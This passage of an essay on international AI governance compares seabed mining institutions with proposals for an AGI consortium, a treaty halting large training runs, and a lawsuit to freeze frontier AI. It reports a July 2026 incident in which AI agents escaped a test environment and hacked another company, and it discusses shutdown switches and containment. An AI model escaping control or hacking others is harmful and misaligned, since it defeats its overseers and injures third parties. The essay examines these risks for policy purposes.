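The United States refused to sign in 1982, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) rewrote the terms to win them over, citing "a growing reliance on market principles". It kept the paired sites but dropped the duty to sell technology. The Enterprise must now buy technology on the open market or find a partner. If that fails, the Authority may ask mining companies to cooperate on terms that respect their intellectual property. Governments no longer have to pay for the Enterprise's first mine.

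The agreement also gave industrial countries more power in the Authority's 36-member Council. Three of the Council's groups have only four members each: large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining and large exporters. When the Council can't reach consensus, it needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any group can block the decision, so three countries in one of these small groups can stop a proposal.

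Refusing a mining company is even harder. If the Authority's experts recommend approving an application, it goes ahead unless the Council rejects it with two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every group. Two members of a four-member group can save an application that the other 34 Council members oppose. An international AI authority with the same rule would find it very difficult to refuse a training run that its experts had recommended.

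These concessions brought in most of the industrial countries, and the Authority now has more than 170 members. The United States is not one of them, because the Senate never ratified the treaty. In July 2026 the members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

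### The United States goes ahead alone

A 1980 law allows the US government to license mining in international waters. Congress intended the law to apply until a treaty replaced it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The law was largely dormant until April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under it. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, combined its reviews of exploration and mining permits into one, S&P Global reported.

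The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has applied through its American subsidiary to explore and mine part of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) announced in August that the application was complete. By the end of September, the agency had also certified an apparently separate exploration application from the company. The Center for Biological Diversity and a Hawaiian conservation group sued, complaining that NOAA had not let the public see the documents.

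The Metals Company expects a decision on its larger application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). WorkBoat describes two further steps, a certification and then an environmental impact statement, so that decision may not be the final permit. Other companies are also waiting, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), which announced on December 4 that NOAA had found its exploration application complete.

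Leticia Carvalho, who heads the Seabed Authority, calls mining without its approval a violation of international law. But in July its members could not even agree on whether to ask an international tribunal for an opinion. The Authority has worked for years on rules for commercial mining without finishing them, and 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause. Without mining, it has no profits to share, and some delegates doubt that profits will ever be large. A single owner can move faster. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million in November for access to 31.5 million acres of the United States' own waters, or about 19 cents an acre.

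The applications in international waters overlap with about 80,000 square kilometers that the Authority had reserved under the paired-site rule, an area nearly the size of Austria. Greenpeace also told the July meeting that subsidiaries of The Metals Company had collected survey data under contracts with the Authority, and that the American subsidiary then used the data for its US application. The Authority has lost control of the information about the minerals, even though they are still on the seabed. An AI project that shares its research with member countries would likewise lose control of that research if one of them left.

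### What an international authority could own

Seabed miners can register a claim before they dig because the deposit has a fixed location. Anyone who mines without permission has to keep a ship over the site for a long time, and the nodules they take are missing afterwards. Model weights don't exist until a developer trains the model, so they can't be registered beforehand. Once they exist, a thief can send a copy across a border without the owner noticing.

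Training is the closest thing in AI to digging. Take a run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each managing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10²⁷ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds,

or more than nine months. Newer chips would shorten this, but the developer would still need a huge building with its own power supply, which satellites and inspectors can find. An international authority could own such data centers, or require developers to register every large run before it starts. A treaty could also forbid these runs without sharing anything, as some campaigners discussed in the next section want.

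The paired-site rule would suit the land and power for a data center better than the chips inside. A developer that gave up half its chips would lose equipment it had paid for, whereas a seabed company gives up half of what it found. A developer could instead be required to find two equally good sites, each with a gigawatt of electricity, and let the authority choose one. The authority would then need around $38 billion to build on its site. The Enterprise has had a similar problem for three decades, because it has first claim on the reserved areas but no mine.

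A joint laboratory could hold a model's weights if it kept them secret. It could treat them as the treaty treats the seabed, banning their sale but letting anyone with permission buy the model's answers. Rivals could still train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation.

No authority could hold published methods or released weights on behalf of all countries, because everyone is already free to use them and there is nothing left to share out.

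### Who would vote in a joint laboratory?

Recent proposals for a joint laboratory are mostly modeled on two other institutions, CERN and Intelsat. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the physics center near Geneva, in 1954. Each member has one vote in its council, however much it pays. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned AI gigafactories to CERN in February 2025, but in practice they would be shared computing centers under EuroHPC's board. CERN publishes its results, which is harmless in particle physics but would be a serious mistake for a laboratory trying to keep a dangerous model under control.

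Intelsat was founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, and its members voted in proportion to what they invested. The United States began with 61 percent. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the United States always needed the support of at least one other member. Its share later fell below half as other countries used the system more. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, from the research organization Forethought, suggests this precedent without claiming that it is better than CERN, and leaves the voting shares for later.

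Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" founded by nine countries. Five of them already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Member countries would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

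The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. All countries that cooperate would share another 10 percent, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all its fellow founders together would have

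52 + 15 = 67 percent,

which is barely enough. The other countries could never reach two-thirds without the United States, which would therefore have a veto.

This looks like a real limit on American power, but it depends on who buys the remaining shares. Companies may own shares and may not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only countries' shares counted, the American portion would be

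52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5 percent,

and the United States could make every major decision alone. Forethought's summary prevents this with a second condition, that two-thirds of the founders must also agree. Any four of the nine could then block a major decision. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves that condition out, and it is probably the most important sentence to put back.

| Body | Votes | Who can block a major decision |
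|---|---|---|
| Security Council under the Baruch Plan | One each for 11 members | Any five members; no single country |
| Seabed Authority's Council | One each for 36 members | Three members of a four-member group |
| CERN | One per country | No single country |
| Intelsat in 1964 | By investment; United States 61 percent | The United States; most of the others together |
| Intelsat for AGI | By ownership; United States 52 percent | The United States; any four founders, if the second condition applies |

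Forethought also proposes physical safeguards. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, much as Acheson and Lilienthal's group wanted to spread out nuclear plants. The leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut the data centers down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This protects a stored model well but is less useful once the model is running, because chips normally need the decrypted weights to produce answers, and half of those chips would be in the United States.

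Forethought expects the United States to join because it would share the costs, secure its supply of chips and give up little. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. But a deal in which the United States gives up little leaves less for everyone else. The founders have about 9 percent of the world's people and would start with two-thirds of the shares. Forethought calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and worries about deadlock in the Security Council.

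China could join later as an ordinary member. If it stayed out, it would have to stop training frontier models to receive a share of the profits and keep its AI-related trade. Chinese officials could make Gromyko's complaint that the country behind must stop first while the leader keeps what it has. They might accept these terms if the benefits were large and came before Chinese developers had given up anything they couldn't rebuild, but the draft offers non-members a share of profits that may be years away.

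The draft treaty would require permission for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that, so a country could have built models close to the frontier without permission. The project could lower the threshold, but the draft does not list this among the major decisions, so the United States could set the threshold alone.

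## Demands to forbid superintelligence without public consent

An international laboratory would let its member countries decide together how to build advanced AI. Some campaigners instead want the right to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task. They don't ask for shares, board seats or computing time.

People don't need to own anything to demand that superintelligence be forbidden without public consent. If a factory fills the air with lead dust, the parents next door can object on behalf of their children, even if the factory's owner has perfect title to the land and the machines. Their objection is based on the harm to their children, whereas Infirm could stop Able from planting only because he jointly owned the field. A developer could not answer a complaint like the parents' by proving that it owns its chips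 and weights.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. Its signatories want the development of superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until it has "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Among those who signed are the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

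Developers would have to meet both conditions, so the public could keep the ban in place even if every scientist were satisfied. This makes sense because scientists can judge whether people can control a system, but they have no special authority over whether people should accept its other effects. The introduction to the Statement, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions economic obsolescence and loss of civil liberties as well as extinction.

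The Statement does not define how much public support counts as strong, or whose support counts. In the institute's poll of Americans, quoted in a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until someone proves it safe, and 5 percent supported the current fast, unregulated development. The poll is good evidence that people want the safety condition, but weaker evidence that they want the public-support condition, because someone who wants proof of safety may be happy to leave the rest to experts.

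### A treaty to stop large training runs

A month later, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty to implement such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, so the ban would cover models far below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

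Unlike the authority in the Baruch Plan, the treaty's members would not take over the dangerous equipment. Owners would keep their chips, but anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to put them in a monitored facility. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 16 chips would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 156 million seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. They could complete a run of 10²² operations in 18 days, so someone with a small private cluster could evade the monitoring but would struggle to break the ban.

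That margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years, a legal run could produce what takes 27 times as much compute now. At the faster, sixfold rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, it could match a run of

10²⁴ × 6³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁶

operations today, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

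An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, so any decision that needed a majority would need both governments. Other powerful countries could join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives other countries a larger role. In his plan, a new international agency would settle the limits on compute with all the signatory countries, and each country would then make them law.

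Scher and colleagues expect a halt that could last decades. The conditions they suggest for ending it include years of success in alignment research (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. They cite the Statement on Superintelligence as a call for a ban like theirs, but their conditions do not include public support. The two governments could presumably end the halt even if most people still opposed superintelligence.

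### The lawsuit in San Francisco

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court, seeking a ban without waiting for a treaty. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask the judge to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its own best system on that date, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) explains. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

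California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves,
- developing superintelligence or AI as capable as people,
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks,
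- deploying systems that hack other people's computers,
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms the health or property of a whole community. They don't dispute that the companies own their models, but an owner can still commit a nuisance, as the owner of a lead factory can on his own land.

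Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The four groups argue that they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so this part of the case may survive.

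The plaintiffs' evidence includes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked another company. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of danger but a much weaker case that a court may suspend a whole technology. Courts usually try to fit an order to the harm the plaintiffs have proved, so the July incident would more easily support an order to run tests on sealed computers than an order to stop developing better models.

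Government plaintiffs have mostly asked courts to impose conditions on AI development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states sought in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that they were aligned with human values. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the July incident under the same law as the nonprofits (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). He doesn't have to show that he lost anything, because he acts for the people of the state.

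AI users in Florida and California made the opposite complaint, suing four of the companies for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users argue that competitors are not allowed to agree to slow down together. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the nonprofits' suit and no defendant had filed a response.

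### When Nozick would forbid a risk

Nozick's entitlement theory protects owners, but he also thought people may sometimes forbid an owner's risky acts. In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he describes each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others may cross it without consent if they compensate that person afterward.

Nozick concluded that people may forbid acts that cause general fear, even if the attacker could compensate every victim. If anyone were allowed to break your arm as long as he then paid you enough to make up for it, you would still be afraid, and if nobody ever broke it, you would get nothing for years of fear. Nozick also objected that a payment that only just makes up for the injury gives the attacker the whole benefit of the deal, whereas a victim who could refuse might bargain for more.

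Nozick did not want to forbid driving just because it occasionally kills someone, so he would allow many risky acts if the people who did them compensated anyone they injured. He could not say how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights, and he thought the natural-rights tradition gave little guidance.

On this view, an activity that carries a serious chance of extinction is a strong candidate for prohibition, because nobody would be left to receive compensation and many people are already afraid. But relying on fear is a weakness, since campaigners could create a right to ban something by frightening people, and a developer could avoid a ban by keeping the danger secret. It would be better to ask what people would fear if they knew the facts, but the answer depends on the size of the risk, which is disputed.

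Nozick also hesitated to forbid acts that become dangerous only if someone later decides to do wrong. This reasoning would protect a developer that trains a model and keeps it locked away, if the only danger came from a decision to release it, but not a developer whose model might escape during training or testing without any further decision.

### Would a developer be owed compensation?

Nozick thought that people who forbid a risky act for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. In his example, others forbid a man with epilepsy to drive because he might have an accident, though he may never have one. He then struggles to get to work, and they should compensate him for that disadvantage. If taxis cost him $5,000 a year and a car would have cost him $3,000, a reasonable payment would be $2,000.

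Nozick's principle of compensation covers risky activities, such as driving to work, that almost everyone engages in and can't give up without serious disadvantage. He designed it to exclude someone who plays Russian roulette with other people's heads and a manufacturer with an unusually dangerous process. Training a superintelligence resembles the dangerous process much more than it resembles driving to work. If it were forbidden, OpenAI would therefore have no claim to compensation for the profits it might have made.

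Its employees have a better claim, because earning a living is an ordinary activity. Suppose the treaty kept 20,000 researchers from working in their field and each received two years' pay at $100,000 while finding other work. That would cost

20,000 × 2 × $100,000 = $4 billion,

which the governments could easily afford. Many of the researchers would find good jobs quickly and be owed less. A university laboratory that had to move 20 harmless chips to a monitored building might also deserve its moving costs.

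### Soares's apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that even a strict libertarian should object to what AI companies are doing. Libertarians generally agree that a factory owner should pay for the damage his lead dust causes. If he might cause more damage than he can pay for, he should carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits when things go well and leaves his neighbors with the losses when they don't, which Soares regards as a form of theft.

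Ordinary insurance doesn't work for human extinction, because an insurer would sell a policy for a few dollars knowing that nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore proposes that developers pay everyone in advance for the risk of killing them. He calls this "apocalypse insurance", though it is a price for permission to impose the risk rather than insurance. He compares it to charging airlines a tiny amount for the chance that a plane crashes into your house.

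The cost depends on the chance of extinction. Take a population of 8 billion and value each life at $1 million. For a 1 percent risk, developers would owe

8 billion × 0.01 × $1 million = $80 trillion,

or $10,000 per person. The companies covered by the Sanders bill were worth $14 trillion in June, so they couldn't pay even if they sold everything they had. For a risk of one in 100,000, they would owe

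8 billion × 0.00001 × $1 million = $80 billion,

or $10 per person. Amazon alone plans to spend more than twice that on capital projects in 2026. The same principle thus forbids the technology at one probability and permits it at another.

The value assigned to a life also affects the totals, but much less than the estimate of the risk does. American regulators use about $13 million per life instead of $1 million, which would raise both totals thirteenfold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 0.38 percent among forecasters with strong records and 3 percent among AI specialists. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk at around 10 percent. At $1 million per life, these three estimates imply payments of $30 trillion, $240 trillion and $800 trillion.

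These sums cover all of AI over many decades, so the amount for a single model would be smaller. If the 0.38 percent were split equally among 100 models, each model's share would be about $300 billion. A few of the largest technology companies might be able to pay that once, but it is hundreds of times the cost of a training run.

Soares accepts that a developer might pay partly with a share of the wealth it expects to create, which leaves a large loophole. A company that planned to keep a tenth of an enormous future fortune could promise the public another hundredth, claim it had paid, and carry on as before. The promise would be worthless unless the public could enforce it against a company that by then controlled a superintelligence. Requiring cash in advance would avoid this problem.

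### Who sets the odds?

Soares would like large prediction markets to estimate the risk. Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, so the pessimist would receive money now and repay more if the world survives. If both sides think the risk over the next year is 1 percent, and interest rates are zero, $100 now is a fair exchange for $101.01 next year. If they think it is one in 100,000, the fair repayment is $100.001. That extra tenth of a cent is too small to notice next to the risk that the borrower defaults. A market might therefore detect a risk of several percent, but it couldn't measure small risks precisely enough to determine whether a developer owed $80 billion or ten times that.

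Somebody would have to choose the probability that an activity will end the world, and a libertarian has reason to distrust whoever does. An official could justify banning almost anything by assigning it a small probability. At $1 million per life, even one chance in 25 million of killing everyone amounts to an expected cost of $320 million.

Murray Rothbard would allow force only against direct and overt threats. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he argued that once vague future dangers justify force, any tyranny becomes excusable. He also criticized Robert Nozick for letting people forbid acts merely because they were risky. On Rothbard's view, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked could sue for its losses, but nobody could forbid OpenAI to train its next model because of what that model might do.

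Rothbard's rule works well when victims can defend themselves or sue once the threat becomes obvious. If a superintelligence could disable its opponents before they understood what was happening, the rule would forbid self-defense until it was too late to work. A man who stores leaking dynamite in his cellar has threatened nobody, but few neighbors would wait for it to explode before acting. They would know that dynamite has exploded elsewhere, though, and nobody has ever seen a superintelligence. The July incident is some evidence of danger because it shows that containment can fail, but it doesn't show that the next failure would kill anyone.

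This objection seems strong against a ban based on a risk of one in 100,000 and weak against one based on a risk of 10 percent. Between those levels, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Rothbard placed it on the person who wants to use force. The Statement places it on developers, as drug regulators place it on manufacturers. The Statement's rule is easier to justify when a mistake is irreversible, but it could block superintelligence forever if nobody can prove it safe without building something close to it.

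### People who would lose by waiting

A ban could also cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million a year. A ban that removed a 1 percent risk of extinction would save 80 million lives on average, so it would be worth a delay of up to

80 million ÷ 6 million ≈ 13 years.

If the risk were one in 100,000, the ban would save 80,000 lives on average, and the benefit would be gone after five days. (This counts only people alive now. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay.)

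Nozick's example of a medical researcher who may keep his drug to himself does not answer this objection, because the researcher only refuses to sell. The ban would stop a willing developer from helping willing patients, who could fairly complain that other people were interfering with them. They could make this complaint even if they had no right to the researcher's drug or to the medicines that a superintelligence might invent.

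Supporters of a ban can reply that the patients want to save themselves by endangering people who haven't agreed. They could also reduce the patients' loss, since the draft treaty leaves room for specialized medical AI and its members could spend more on other research. Nozick similarly would have the public help pay for taxis for an epileptic who is barred from driving.

### One person who refuses

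Soares bases his proposal on trade, in which both sides agree to a price, but eight billion people would not all agree to the same price. Someone with $50 million may not accept a 1 percent risk of death for any sum, and someone who objects to superintelligence on religious grounds may not accept any risk. If developers need everyone's actual agreement, one such person can stop them.

If a public body instead sets a standard price of $10,000 and lets developers proceed once they pay it, nobody can hold out. But then people who would have refused the money must take the risk anyway, which Soares calls theft. Parents would also have to accept payment for their children, and nobody could pay people who aren't born yet. A standard price makes sense for planes flying overhead because hardly anyone minds so small a risk, but it looks much less like trade when a large minority would refuse the money.

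Letting each person veto the project is also a problem, because delay harms people too. If a single opponent can forbid superintelligence, a dying patient whom it might save could ask why she can't forbid the ban. A strict libertarian would answer that the opponent is refusing to have a risk imposed on him, whereas the patient is asking for help. That answer is less convincing when the risk to him is tiny and her death is nearly certain.

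### Rivals who carry on

A ban that covers only some developers may just change who builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries might gain a couple of years if they didn't enforce it elsewhere. Their draft agreement therefore provides for export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and for more forceful action to disrupt a project if those fail. It goes well beyond the American chip controls because it would also require the two leading countries to stop.

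Even if the San Francisco plaintiffs won, the court order would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. It would also limit each defendant to the capability of its own best model when the nonprofits sued. Meta could not build a model as capable as Anthropic's best if its own was weaker at that time.

Developers often say they reduce the danger by staying ahead of less careful rivals. This may be true, but it makes responsibility hard to assign. Suppose either of two companies would create a 1 percent risk by building a certain model, and the risk would be no higher if both built it. Each can say it adds nothing to the danger because the other will build it anyway. If the public accepts this excuse from both, neither pays anything toward the $80 trillion. It would be fairer to hold them jointly responsible, as courts sometimes do when two polluters poison the same river.

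The excuse is stronger for a company that would agree to stop if its rivals did. Such a company should support a treaty and welcome an antitrust exception for joint pauses.

### Whose consent?

The campaigners agree that developers should not decide alone, but their proposals give the decision to different people.

| Who decides | Who can keep the ban in place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every person | Anyone who refuses | One person can overrule everybody else |
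| A majority | Half the voters | The minority must accept a risk or a delay that it rejected |
| States, under the draft treaty | The United States or China, if both must agree to end it | Most countries have no vote on the Council |
| A court | The judge, subject to appeal | Nobody's consent is necessary, and the order binds only the defendants |

Of these, a majority vote seems closest to what the Statement's signatories mean by public buy-in. If the whole world voted and 60 percent accepted the risk, 3.2 billion people would face it against their will. Requiring 80 percent would halve that number but let a fifth of humanity deny everyone else the benefits. Nozick would not accept either result, since he thought a vote can't take away a person's rights. There is also no worldwide election, and a poll is a poor substitute because people answer it in seconds and the wording can sway them.

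Governments can negotiate and enforce a ban, which voters can't do by themselves. But the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people, and Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. The two governments could bring the treaty closer to what the Statement demands by promising not to lift the ban until their own legislatures and a large majority of the other members approve.

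A court does not decide by majority preference, so it can protect a minority that no legislature will listen to, and it must hear evidence from both sides. But a San Francisco judge would be deciding for the whole world under a law about business practices, at the request of four unelected groups. California's legislature could change that law, and Congress could override it. A narrower order, such as one requiring outside tests before each larger training run, would be easier to defend because it would give elected governments time to decide whether to forbid the technology.
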